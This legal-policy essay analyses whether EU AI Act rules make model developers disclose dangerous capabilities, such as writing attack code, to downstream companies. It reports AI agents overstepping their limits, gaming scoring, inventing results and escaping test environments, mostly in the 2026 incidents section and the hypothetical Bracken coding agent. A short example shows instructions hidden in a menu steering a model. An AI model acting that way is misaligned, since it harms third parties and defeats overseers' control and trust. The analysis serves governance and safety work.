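A downstream provider may be able to read a summary of the Model Report. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish one "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

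The condition gives the developer a lot of discretion, because the developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. A downstream provider could argue that it is. If the software company knew that Bracken could write attack code, it could block requests unrelated to appointments, which would reduce the risk a little. The argument is much stronger for a company whose product lets the model run commands on customers' computers.

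Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or a later one that has been through the full assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A flagship that outperforms all earlier models is unlikely to qualify, but a cheaper model released a few months later might, and a company making a booking assistant would quite possibly choose the cheaper one.

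The second draft of the rule was stricter. It committed signatories to publishing redacted versions of their Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards, and proposed publication within five days of the model's EU release as an indicator of compliance. The drafters had already softened the commitment by then because providers had complained that publishing whole reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The final version has no deadline and requires publication only where necessary, although signatories may publish more.

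### Does any safety finding go to downstream providers directly?

No measure in the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to send their findings to downstream providers. An introductory recital recognises the importance of cooperating with these providers and says that cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk. A downstream provider could cite the recital when requesting such an agreement, but the recital does not oblige the signatory to accept.

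The chapter's examples of safety measures also include tools that others can use to reduce risks. A developer might offer the software company a filter for dangerous requests, and the company could reasonably infer that the model was able to help with such requests. But the developer can choose other measures instead.

Where the chapter mentions downstream providers in a specific commitment, the information mostly comes from them rather than going to them. Signatories must help them report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. If Bracken contributed to a serious cyberattack, the developer would normally have to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement, but it would have no corresponding commitment to warn other companies that build on Bracken.

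Outside researchers may publish some of the information that downstream providers do not receive. Unless the similarly-safe exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The software company could then read the published results, but only if a researcher had chosen to study the capability in question.

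### The position for Sorrel and Bracken

| Who might learn about the attack code? | Sorrel (no systemic risk) | Bracken (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | On request, from results that Article 53(1)(a) requires in the file | By the time of release, from the Model Report, or shortly afterwards if the developer delays it |
| National authorities | Through the AI Office, if strictly necessary | Through the AI Office, if strictly necessary |
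| The public | No required disclosure | A high-level summary, if necessary and no exception applies |
| The software company | Nothing specific on the Form, but it can request more | Nothing specific on the Form, but it can request more and read any public summary |

The software company is entitled to the same kinds of information about both models. Bracken's developer must do far more under the Act, but none of its extra duties adds an item to Annex XII or an entry to the part of the Form meant for the company.

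Developers of models like Bracken are more likely to have tested for dangerous capabilities than developers of models like Sorrel. Sorrel's developer tested for attack code although Article 55 did not require it to, but another developer with a model of the same size might never have run the test. Bracken's developer must assess cyber offence and put the results in writing, so if the software company asks what the tests found, the developer can't plausibly reply that it doesn't know.

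## What do downstream providers need to know about dangerous capabilities?

How much a downstream provider needs to know depends on what its product lets the model do. If the dental booking assistant can only read a calendar and send confirmations, its maker doesn't need to know whether the model can write attack code. A company that lets the same model run commands on customers' computers needs to know whether the model can break into other machines, and whether it has ever tried to without being asked. Makers of high-risk systems also need certain facts about the model to carry out their legal duties properly, though whether this gives them a right to those facts is a separate question.

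### Three duties and the facts they depend on

The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on the company that puts the finished system on the market, even if another company made the model inside it. Three of these duties depend heavily on how the model behaves.

| Duty | What the system's maker must do | What only the model provider is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and evaluate risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | What the model turned out to be able to do beyond its intended tasks |
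| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Describe the circumstances that may lead to those risks | The circumstances in which the model misbehaved during testing |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each, and resist attempts to manipulate the system | Which attacks got past the model's safeguards, and how often |

An automated examiner for a university programming course, for example, would probably be high-risk because it assesses students. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how the company that makes such a system must manage risk. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when universities use the system as intended. It must estimate how serious those risks are, as well as the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against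 the risks, test the system before release against thresholds set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must keep reviewing these steps throughout the system's life.

Which misuse is foreseeable depends partly on the model. Students will predictably try to get the examiner to do something other than mark their work. If the model can write working attack code and mild pressure is enough to overcome its refusals, a student might use it to access other students' records. With a much weaker model, the same student would fail, and the company could reasonably give the possibility little weight.

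Article 9 doesn't specify whose knowledge makes a risk "known". Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, point out that if nobody could foresee a capability before training, nobody can list its risks before release, and that some risks become identifiable only once many people are using a system. This applies to capabilities nobody has found. But if the model's developer has already tested whether the model can write attack code and found that it can, a downstream provider may miss the risk only because the developer didn't pass on the result.

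The duty covers only risks that the system's maker can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. This limit would seldom excuse a company that can't alter the model, because the company still decides what the model connects to and what to tell its customers. According to *Recital 65*, the company need not give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but the instructions for use should mention the risks.

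Article 13 makes those instructions compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that they must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover, among other things, known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. Suppose the developer found that the model refuses dangerous requests reliably in English but often complies in Hungarian. A university in Budapest would want to know, and the examiner's maker can hardly warn it without knowing about the problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make the same point about misuse in general in *Regulating AI Agents*, where they write that a system's maker can pass on only what the model provider has disclosed to it. Yet Annex XII has no item on misuse or known failures.

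Article 15, the most technical of the three, requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It gives no number, as Paul and Nandy note, so each company has to choose its own threshold and justify it. The company can measure accuracy itself by comparing the examiner's marks with those of human examiners. Robustness and cybersecurity are harder to measure. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the attacks that a system's maker should guard against where appropriate, including manipulated training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and "model flaws". The company can't inspect the training data. It can try some hostile inputs, but a developer with a team of testers will know of many more that worked.

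These requirements protect the system from attackers. They don't directly cover attacks by the system, but the model's abilities affect how much damage an attacker can do after taking control. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which attackers used a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code. If a hijacked agent could also find flaws in other software, its attacker could exploit those flaws too.

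The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed how some high-risk systems can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, count as meeting those requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that law. Their makers must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

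The Omnibus also created a need for information outside the high-risk rules. Under the new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, the maker of a photo-editing app may have to show that its safeguards are adequate. One of the regulation's recitals lists example safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Under the recital, safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The app's maker knows how well its own filter works, but only the model provider is likely to know what it removed from the training data and how often the model's refusals failed.

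### A bank's 488 questions

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Clara Punzi and colleagues, works through the high-risk duties in detail. The paper, written by researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without further training. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, then scores and ranks the applicants. Recruiters make the final decision.

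The researchers developed the study with the bank's software and compliance teams. They first agreed on terms and on this scenario, then broke down Articles 9 to 15, and the Act's list of what a high-risk system's own technical file must contain, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions include whether the company has analysed the risks of model updates outside its control, and whether it can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts performed by someone else's software. Finally, the researchers compared what the Act and the Code of Practice give a company with what it would need to answer such questions.

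A company can produce some of the evidence itself. Even with a closed model, it can delete a detail from a CV and see whether the score changes. With an open model, it can also examine which features influenced the score. According to Punzi and colleagues, the company lacks the more detailed information that Annex XI reserves for authorities, such as how the developer designed and trained the model and the reasons and assumptions behind its main choices. The developer also has most of the expertise, evaluation resources and bargaining power.

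They conclude that the Code "fails to address the significant information gaps" that the Act leaves for downstream providers. In their view, the Model Documentation Form gives these companies little beyond the legal minimum, and a developer that doesn't sign the Code has wide discretion over how to comply.

The criticism of the Form seems right, though the study overstates one point. It calls Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, but only downstream providers are entitled to the items on outside hardware and software. More importantly, the study compares legal texts, so it shows what developers may withhold, which could be more than they do withhold when a large bank asks. The researchers have not yet tested their questions in user studies, and the bank, as a potential customer of these developers, has an interest in fuller disclosure.

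The study also focuses much more on evidence of compliance than on dangerous capabilities. A bank that scores applicants worries mainly about discrimination and about explaining its decisions, and a model's hacking ability has little to do with either. But letting downstream providers see everything in Annex XI would go further than this problem requires, because they would also see the evaluation results for systemic-risk models, including any on cyberattacks.

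### What agents did in 2026

A model that scores CVs produces text for a recruiter to read. An AI agent uses a model to act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so the model's abilities can have effects before anyone reads its output. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of the serious harm this can cause.

The activity against Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face, so early descriptions of a single rogue agent were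 badly wrong.

The agents did not set out to attack another company. Many treated their assigned tasks as impossible and looked for ways around the automated scoring. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, along the way, they got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained credentials that exposed some of its internal data to the public internet.

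The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They depended on OpenAI for access, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of an episode that lasted about two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

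There have been other such cases. In May 2026, METR had published a report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks. According to The Indian Express, the cases that Anthropic and Meta recently reported were smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

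These incidents show that capable models with tools sometimes go well beyond their instructions, even without a malicious user. Much of the trouble at OpenAI seems to have started with an impossible task, and programmers often give their tools impossible tasks without realising it. The incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, however. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and were working on hacking exercises rather than ordinary jobs such as fixing a customer's website, and forty-four incidents could be many or very few, depending on how many tasks the agents attempted.

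### A coding agent built on Bracken

Suppose a company builds a coding agent on Bracken, the larger of the two invented models. Customers describe a bug, and the agent reads their code, runs commands, downloads whatever it needs from the internet and fixes the bug. Bracken's developer has found in testing that the model can exploit software flaws and sometimes does things it has no permission to do when a task is difficult. The part of the Form given to the company building the agent mentions "programming assistance".

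The company would probably make different choices if the developer told it about both findings.

| Decision | Knowing only about "programming assistance" | Knowing about both findings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Uses Bracken for everything because it writes the best code | Uses a less capable model where that is good enough |
| Network access | Opens the whole internet | Opens only the servers a task needs |
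| Credentials | Lets the agent use the customer's own login | Issues temporary access to one project |
| Approval | Has the customer review the finished repair | Also makes the agent wait before acting outside the project or doing anything hard to undo |
| Monitoring | Keeps logs for finding bugs | Adds alerts for attempts to reach unfamiliar machines, using software the agent can't change |
| Testing | Checks that the repairs work | Also checks what the agent does when a task is impossible or the system denies it access |
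| Instructions | Tells customers to check the code | Also warns them that the agent may exceed its instructions, and explains how to stop it |

The two findings call for different precautions. If the company knew only that Bracken could exploit flaws, it would guard against malicious customers, perhaps by checking customers' identities and blocking requests to attack other people's websites. Those measures wouldn't help if an honest customer asked for a repair and the agent broke into a server to get a file it needed. To prepare for that, the company has to know about Bracken's propensity to do this.

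The company would also struggle to discover the propensity by itself. If Bracken exceeded its instructions in one task out of 2,000, a company that tried the agent on 50 tasks before launch would have a 97.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need to run about 6,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If customers then gave the agent 10,000 tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about five times a day. A large developer can afford thousands of test runs and people to read the results, but a small software company often can't.

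General awareness that models can hack is a poor basis for deciding on precautions, because every restriction makes the product slower or less useful. A competent company might well take most of these precautions anyway. Limiting an agent's network access is sound practice with any model, and after the Hugging Face incident nobody who builds coding agents can claim to be unaware of the risk. But a company whose competitors give their agents full internet access will find it hard to justify blocking most of it because of what another developer's model did. Evidence about Bracken itself, including how often the behaviour appeared and under what conditions, would make the decision much easier.

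Paul and Nandy suggest that a system should pause for human approval before irreversible actions, queue reversible ones for later review, and have people check only a sample of the rest. They also note that agents can act faster than anyone can follow. If the coding agent asked for permission at every step, customers would soon approve everything without looking. To decide which few actions should require approval, the company needs to know which kinds of action Bracken has taken without permission.

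Details about failed safeguards would also be useful. A company might well use a second copy of Bracken to monitor the first. METR used AI models similar to those in the incident to help analyse what the agents had done, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". If Bracken's developer had seen the same credulity in its tests, the agent's maker would do better to choose a different kind of monitor.

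Still, the coding agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent's classification depends on the product or area for which a company intends it, and repairing software is not one of the listed areas. Articles 9, 13 and 15 would then not apply, so the coding agent's maker would have no legal duty under them to consider foreseeable misuse. The examiner's maker does have that duty, even though it has less reason to worry about a model that attacks computers.

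### What changes after the developer's tests

The developer's findings would not be enough to establish how dangerous the coding agent is, because the company building the agent changes the setting in which the model operates and sometimes the model itself. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a downstream company can increase risk by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features, and it can do either by accident.

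Tools mostly affect capabilities. If a model can only chat, someone who wants to attack a server has to copy the model's code, run it, work out why it failed and paste the error message back into the chat. An agent with a command line can do all of this by itself and try again within seconds. The person no longer needs much skill or patience, even though the model has learned nothing new. Other additions, such as software that has a model produce several solutions and pick the best, also help it succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail.

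The gains can be large. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated how much more training computation would have given the same improvement as each technique. For most techniques, the equivalent was more than a fivefold increase, and for many it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, typically used less than 1% of the computation needed for the original training. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable at some tasks while staying far below the one-third threshold at which it would take on a model provider's duties.

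Permissions determine how much damage an ability can do. An agent that can exploit flaws but has access to only one folder on an isolated machine has little to attack. With a system administrator's login, it may not need to exploit any flaws to cause damage. The developer can't know which permissions a customer will grant. Gardhouse and colleagues write that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and environment.

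Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the examples are harmless. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the coding agent's maker trained Bracken on a few thousand of its own bug fixes, it might unknowingly undo some of the training that made the model refuse to write attack code. A developer that had measured this effect could tell the company which tests to repeat afterwards, or supply the tests.

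These experiments used older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Williams and colleagues also acknowledged in March 2025 that verifiable cases of downstream changes causing real harm were "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The mechanism is well supported, but it is less clear how much it matters in practice.

Smaller changes can matter as well. Paul and Nandy give the example of a financial advice chatbot whose maker updates the documents it draws on. The rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%, yet the update probably doesn't count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new conformity assessment, because the model hasn't changed. The maker of a coding agent could likewise change the agent's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting one more tool.

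No customer uses a model exactly as its testers did, so a developer should describe the test conditions along with the results. The difference is a poor reason to withhold the results, even if the developer argues that they would mislead customers. The agent's maker needs to know which tools Bracken had during testing, which safeguards were on, and whether the testers had fine-tuned it. If the testers gave it a command line but no internet connection, a reassuring result is weak evidence about a product that has both.

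## Does "a good understanding of capabilities and limitations" include dangerous ones?

The phrase probably includes a dangerous capability when that capability affects how a company can safely build the model into its product. The company that builds a coding agent on Bracken has a good argument that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to know that the model can exploit software flaws, but a company that uses Bracken to translate restaurant menus has a much weaker one. Neither can be certain, because the article never mentions danger and no court appears to have interpreted it as of early December 2026.

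The phrase has broad, narrow and intermediate readings. None is an official position, and arguments without a named source are inferences from the Act's wording and structure.

### Two requirements joined by "and"

The documentation has to satisfy both requirements in point (b), because the text on the European Commission's Article 53 page joins them with "and". Part (i) covers a good understanding and compliance with the Act, and part (ii) covers the elements in Annex XII.

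A developer can complete every item in Annex XII and still fail to give its customers a good understanding of the model. Suppose a law required the leaflet in a box of pills to enable patients to take the medicine safely and to contain, at a minimum, the name, dose and expiry date. A leaflet with those details would still be unlawful if it left out that the pills are dangerous with alcohol.

Part (i) probably sets a requirement of its own. A developer might argue that it only explains the purpose of the list in part (ii), because legislators decided that anyone who receives the Annex XII elements has a good understanding. But legislators normally put explanations in recitals, and here the same "shall" governs both parts. If the list were always enough, part (i) would add nothing, and EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

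Part (i) also has two aims, understanding and compliance. The coding agent's maker has few duties under the Act, so it would be entitled to very little if it could claim only what it needed for compliance. It has to rely on the aim of understanding instead. But the documentation must only "enable" a good understanding, so the developer isn't at fault if nobody reads it, and a good understanding need not be a complete one.

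### The broad reading: every serious capability the developer knows about

Under the broad reading, a developer must disclose any serious dangerous capability it knows about, whatever the downstream provider is building. The main support for this reading is that "capabilities" is unqualified. Annex XII refers to the tasks a provider intends, so legislators had narrower wording available and chose not to use it in part (i).

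Elsewhere in the rules on general-purpose models, "capabilities" means what a model can actually do. Recital 111 in Hannes Snellman's text uses the word this way when it covers capabilities that come to light after release. These must include unintended ones, because a provider knows its own intentions from the start. It would be odd for the word to cover hacking when the European Commission classifies Bracken as a systemic-risk model, but not when the developer describes it to customers.

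Recital 101 also supports the broad reading, because it links the understanding to integration and to duties under other laws, which for the coding agent might include the Cyber Resilience Act. But the recital mentions only integration, not safe integration. Safety comes from the Act's general aim, which the European Commission summarises in its guidelines as encouraging people to develop and use AI while strongly protecting their health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could integrate Bracken by connecting it to customers' computers without knowing what the model can do there, but that would hardly serve this aim.

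Gardhouse and colleagues give the broad reading some cautious support. They write that the duty "could in principle require disclosure" of the uneven and brittle capabilities of AI agents. They are concerned there with unreliable performance rather than dangerous skills, but the same reasoning applies to both. They also consider the duty underspecified, because a developer could report that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and downstream providers would have few ways under the Act to demand more detail.

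The broad reading needs a threshold for how serious a dangerous capability must be before the developer has to disclose it, and the article doesn't supply one. Bracken can presumably also write a scam email, guess a weak password and explain how to pick a lock. If the developer listed everything harmful that the model could do, few engineers would finish the document, and they might well understand the model less.

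The documentation also can't cover what the developer doesn't know. This gives developers below the systemic-risk threshold an incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities, since they could then avoid awkward disclosures. A regulator might reply that a developer can't give others a good understanding of a model it has made no effort to understand. That seems fair for an obvious question, such as whether a model sold for programming can also attack software, but it would be harsh for an ability that took outside researchers a year to find.

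Propensities are also a problem because the article mentions only capabilities and limitations. Bracken's tendency to exceed its permissions on difficult tasks fits better as a limitation than as a capability, because it makes the model less useful. The new Article 25(2) is only weak evidence against this reading. It refers to "limitations and failure modes", as if these were different things, but legislators added that wording in 2026, two years after they adopted Article 53.

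### The narrow reading: how well the model does its intended tasks

Under the narrow reading, the documentation has to cover only how well the model performs the tasks its provider offers. Bracken's developer would disclose that the model is excellent at Python and unreliable in older programming languages, but it wouldn't have to mention attacks. This reading draws on Annex XII, which deals with intended tasks and the practicalities of connecting a model. A developer could argue that because legislators listed a detail as minor as the maximum size of inputs, they would have mentioned something as important as hacking explicitly if they had meant to include it.

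The omission of evaluation results from point (b) does suggest that downstream providers have no general right to them. But a developer can disclose a conclusion without the results behind it, just as someone selling a house can tell the buyer that the roof leaks without handing over the surveyor's report. For Bracken, two sentences might be enough:

> Bracken can exploit known flaws in unpatched software when it has a command line. On difficult tasks, it sometimes uses access that nobody has given it.

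Recital 101's call for proportionate transparency probably doesn't entitle a developer to disclose less. In the European Commission's text of the recital, proportionate measures "should be laid down", which is an instruction about what rules to write. The Commission seems to read it that way, since its guidelines describe the documentation duty itself as one of the Act's proportionate measures. If legislators have already weighed the burden, a developer can't use the recital to reduce it further. Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, so a court would probably consider the burden anyway. A detailed risk report tailored to each customer would be a heavy burden, but it would be hard for a developer to portray a two-sentence disclosure as one.

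The Act's separate regime for systemic risk is better evidence for the narrow reading. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act addresses misuse mainly through the developers of systemic-risk models, who have the most leverage because they control who gets access to a capability and when. One could conclude that the developer is supposed to make the model safe, the AI Office is supposed to check, and customers don't need to know the details.

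But the Commission's guidelines describe the systemic-risk duties as additional to those that apply to all general-purpose models, so the additional duties don't obviously reduce what Article 53 requires. The argument is also weak for Sorrel, the smaller model, which is outside the systemic-risk class. If the narrow reading were correct, Sorrel's developer could know about the attack code and have no duty to tell anyone unless the AI Office asked.

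A developer could also defend the narrow reading by arguing that Article 53 provides the basics and that contracts provide everything else. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. But this requirement would not help the coding agent's maker, whose product is probably not high-risk.

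Article 25(2) supports both sides. It expressly requires disclosure of known failures, which suggests that legislators could have written the same duty into Article 53. But it also includes those failures in the "necessary information" for complying with the high-risk rules, and Article 53(1)(b) likewise requires documentation that enables compliance. The maker of the automated examiner for university students could therefore argue that known failures of the underlying model are necessary information too.

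The narrow reading's main appeal is predictability. A developer that risks a large fine should be able to work out in advance what to write, and that is much easier for performance on a list of intended tasks than for "any serious dangerous capability". This is a good reason for the Commission to publish guidance and be lenient in early cases, but a less convincing reason to read "capabilities" as "intended capabilities".

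### The intermediate reading: what matters to the product

Under the intermediate reading, a developer must disclose a dangerous capability if a competent company would need to know about it to integrate the model safely or comply with the Act. A workable test is whether the information would change a decision about the product, such as which tools the company gives the model or what it warns customers about.

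*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* supports a similar reading. Punzi and colleagues write that Recital 101 guides the interpretation of Article 53, and that transparency should be proportionate to what downstream providers need to meet their obligations under the Act and other applicable rules. If so, proportionality can increase what a developer must disclose as well as reduce it. The maker of a coding agent would be entitled to more information than the maker of a menu translator because it needs more to meet its obligations. The paper is about recruitment and doesn't consider hacking, but this argument doesn't depend on the type of product.

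The wording of part (i) is a problem for the intermediate reading, because it refers to the capabilities of the model without adding "that matter to the product". That limit has to come from the recital, which can help explain the article but can't rewrite it. Still, whether an understanding is "good" depends on what it is for, and the recital at least identifies that. An understanding good enough for translating menus may be dangerously inadequate for running commands on a stranger's computer.

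It is also unclear how a developer could apply the test, because it often doesn't know what its customers are building. If Bracken has 50,000 business customers, its developer can't study each product, but it can write for types of product, with one note for companies that give the model a command line and another for those that let it browse the web. Annex XII already requires the developer to name the types of system that can incorporate the model. If it lists autonomous systems, it can foresee that their makers will want to know how Bracken behaves when no one is monitoring it.

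Once the developer has written such notes, it has little reason to withhold them from the company that translates menus. If it gives all its customers the same document, it will disclose much the same information under the broad and intermediate readings. The choice between the readings matters more when a developer controls how customers use a model, for example by selling a version that can only translate.

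### A coding agent and a menu translator

With the menu translator, a restaurant pastes in its menu, Bracken produces an English version, and the restaurant prints it. The model can't browse the web, open files or run commands. The table shows whether Bracken's developer would have to disclose its two findings to the maker of each product.

| Product and finding | Narrow reading | Intermediate reading | Broad reading |
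|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: Bracken can exploit software flaws | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent: Bracken sometimes exceeds its permissions | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, if "limitations" covers propensities |
| Menu translator: Bracken can exploit software flaws | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Menu translator: Bracken sometimes exceeds its permissions | No | No, while the model has no tools | Yes, if "limitations" covers propensities |

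If the product is a coding agent, even the narrow reading probably covers Bracken's tendency to exceed its permissions. The developer lists programming assistance as an intended use, and a model that fixes a bug by breaking into someone's server does that task badly. A developer relying on the narrow reading might therefore still have to disclose the more worrying of its two findings.

The translator's maker has some reason to care about hacking, because a user could paste in a request for attack code instead of a menu, and Bracken might comply. But the maker can block most such requests by rejecting text that doesn't look like a menu, and a user who wants attack code can get it more easily elsewhere.

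A more ordinary limitation could do greater harm. Suppose Bracken sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text it is translating. If a prankster added a line to the menu telling it to mark every dish as free of nuts, a customer with a nut allergy could die. Under all three readings, the developer would have to disclose this weakness because it affects an intended task. A company that asked only about "dangerous capabilities" might miss it.

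The answers can also change when the product changes. If the translator's maker later lets Bracken log in to restaurants' websites and update menus, Bracken's tendency to exceed permissions becomes highly relevant. The developer may never hear about the new feature, so the maker would have to notice that it needs more information.

The intermediate reading fits the article best. The narrow reading leaves part (i) with very little effect, and the broad one has no obvious limit. But a court could reasonably prefer the broad reading, which is closer to the literal wording, and rely on the word "good" to exclude trivial capabilities.

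### Can a developer wait for the question?

The Code of Practice lets downstream providers ask for information missing from the standard documentation. Under Measure 1.2, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, a signatory publishes contact details, provides the items on the Form that are meant for downstream providers, and supplies additional information on request. A downstream provider can get what it needs to comply with the Act and to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations "relevant for its integration" into the provider's own system. The signatory must reply within a reasonable time and, except in exceptional circumstances, within 14 days. It may still protect its trade secrets.

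This is very close to the intermediate reading, and it helps when developers don't know what their customers are building. The coding agent's maker can describe its product and ask what Bracken does with a command line.

The Act less clearly permits a developer to say nothing until somebody asks. Point (a) requires the developer to provide documentation to authorities only "upon request", but point (b) lacks those words, and the documentation that the developer makes available under it must itself enable a good understanding. Measure 1.2 concerns additional information that is necessary for that understanding. If that information really is necessary, documentation without it does not enable a good understanding, and a company that never asks for it has received less than the Act requires.

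Unusual needs are an exception. Nobody would expect the standard documentation to cover how well Bracken reads Faroese medical abbreviations, so it makes sense for a hospital supplier to request that information. That reasoning doesn't apply to a capability that would matter to almost every maker of coding agents. The Code can add a request procedure to the developer's duty, but it probably can't make the duty depend on a request.

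The "and" in Measure 1.2 is also awkward. Article 53 requires the documentation to serve both understanding and compliance, but the Code can be read as requiring every request to serve both. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's account of the rules, says that a request has to be relevant for integration and enable the company to comply with the Act. If that is correct, the coding agent's maker could be refused information it badly needs because it has so few duties to comply with. It would make more sense to let a company request whatever it needs for either purpose.

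A company also can't ask about a specific fact it has never heard of. It can ask an open question, such as "What has Bracken done in tests that its instructions did not permit?", and a candid developer would answer it. But the developer decides whether the information is necessary, and only the developer knows what it is. If an engineer asks about "security issues", the developer may send a page about encryption and leave out what Bracken did in tests.

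The measure doesn't commit signatories to saying when they have withheld information. A reply of "we have nothing further to provide" could mean that the tests found nothing, or that the developer found something and considered it irrelevant. The procedure works tolerably for a well-known danger such as unauthorised access, but much less well for one that hasn't yet been in the news.

### How the promise changed between March and July 2025

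The third draft of the Code, which Oliver and Bommasani introduced in March 2025, contained a broader promise and a vaguer deadline.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form items for downstream providers | Signatories provide them, "proactively" according to the introductory note | Signatories provide them, but the note no longer contains the word |
| Additional information | Signatories provide whatever is necessary | Signatories provide what is necessary if a downstream provider requests it |
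| Capabilities and limitations covered | Those of the model | Those "relevant for its integration" into the requester's system |
| Deadline | "In a timely manner" | A reasonable time, normally no more than 14 days |
| What downstream providers need, according to the recitals | "Significant understanding" | "A good understanding" |

The draft commitment followed Article 53(1)(b)(i) closely. It didn't make disclosure conditional on a request, so Bracken's developer would have had to work out what coding-agent makers needed to know. That would have suited a small company that didn't know what to ask, although the company could have waited a long time for the information because "timely" has no fixed meaning. The final version is better for a company that already suspects something and has a launch in three weeks.

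The final introductory note doesn't explain the change. Practicality is a likely reason, since a developer can hardly anticipate the needs of every product. But the drafters could have kept the general commitment and added a right to ask questions with a 14-day deadline. Instead, they required a request for any additional information.

The removal of "proactively" probably matters less. In the final text, signatories still "will provide" the downstream items on the Form, and that sentence doesn't mention a request. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, also describes the final chapter as requiring providers to inform downstream providers proactively. A developer might argue that disclosure is required only on request, because another sentence says downstream providers can use the contact details to "request access" to the documentation, but that sentence can simply mean that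 they need to know where to write.

The March draft shows that the drafters once thought they could commit developers to meeting the duty in full, without waiting for questions, though none of this drafting history determines what the Act means.

### Who could settle the question

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 repeat that downstream providers need a good understanding of models and their capabilities. They explain which models and companies the rules cover, when the open-source exemption applies and how enforcement works, but not what the documentation must contain. For specific measures, they refer providers to codes of practice. Neither the guidelines nor the Code makes clear whether a developer has to mention the attack code.

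Veale and Quintais's *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds many "inclarities, tensions and contradictions" in the Act's provisions on these models, and between the provisions and guidance such as the Code. The paper leaves aside the systemic-risk rules, so its criticism covers duties that also apply to ordinary models. That is a good reason not to assume the Code settles what Article 53 means, but it doesn't establish which of the three readings is right.

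The Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly work on this part of the Act, sets out competing interpretations and the best arguments for each. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the Commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A developer with a reasonable argument for not disclosing dangerous capabilities may therefore feel safe relying on it, at least until somebody challenges it.

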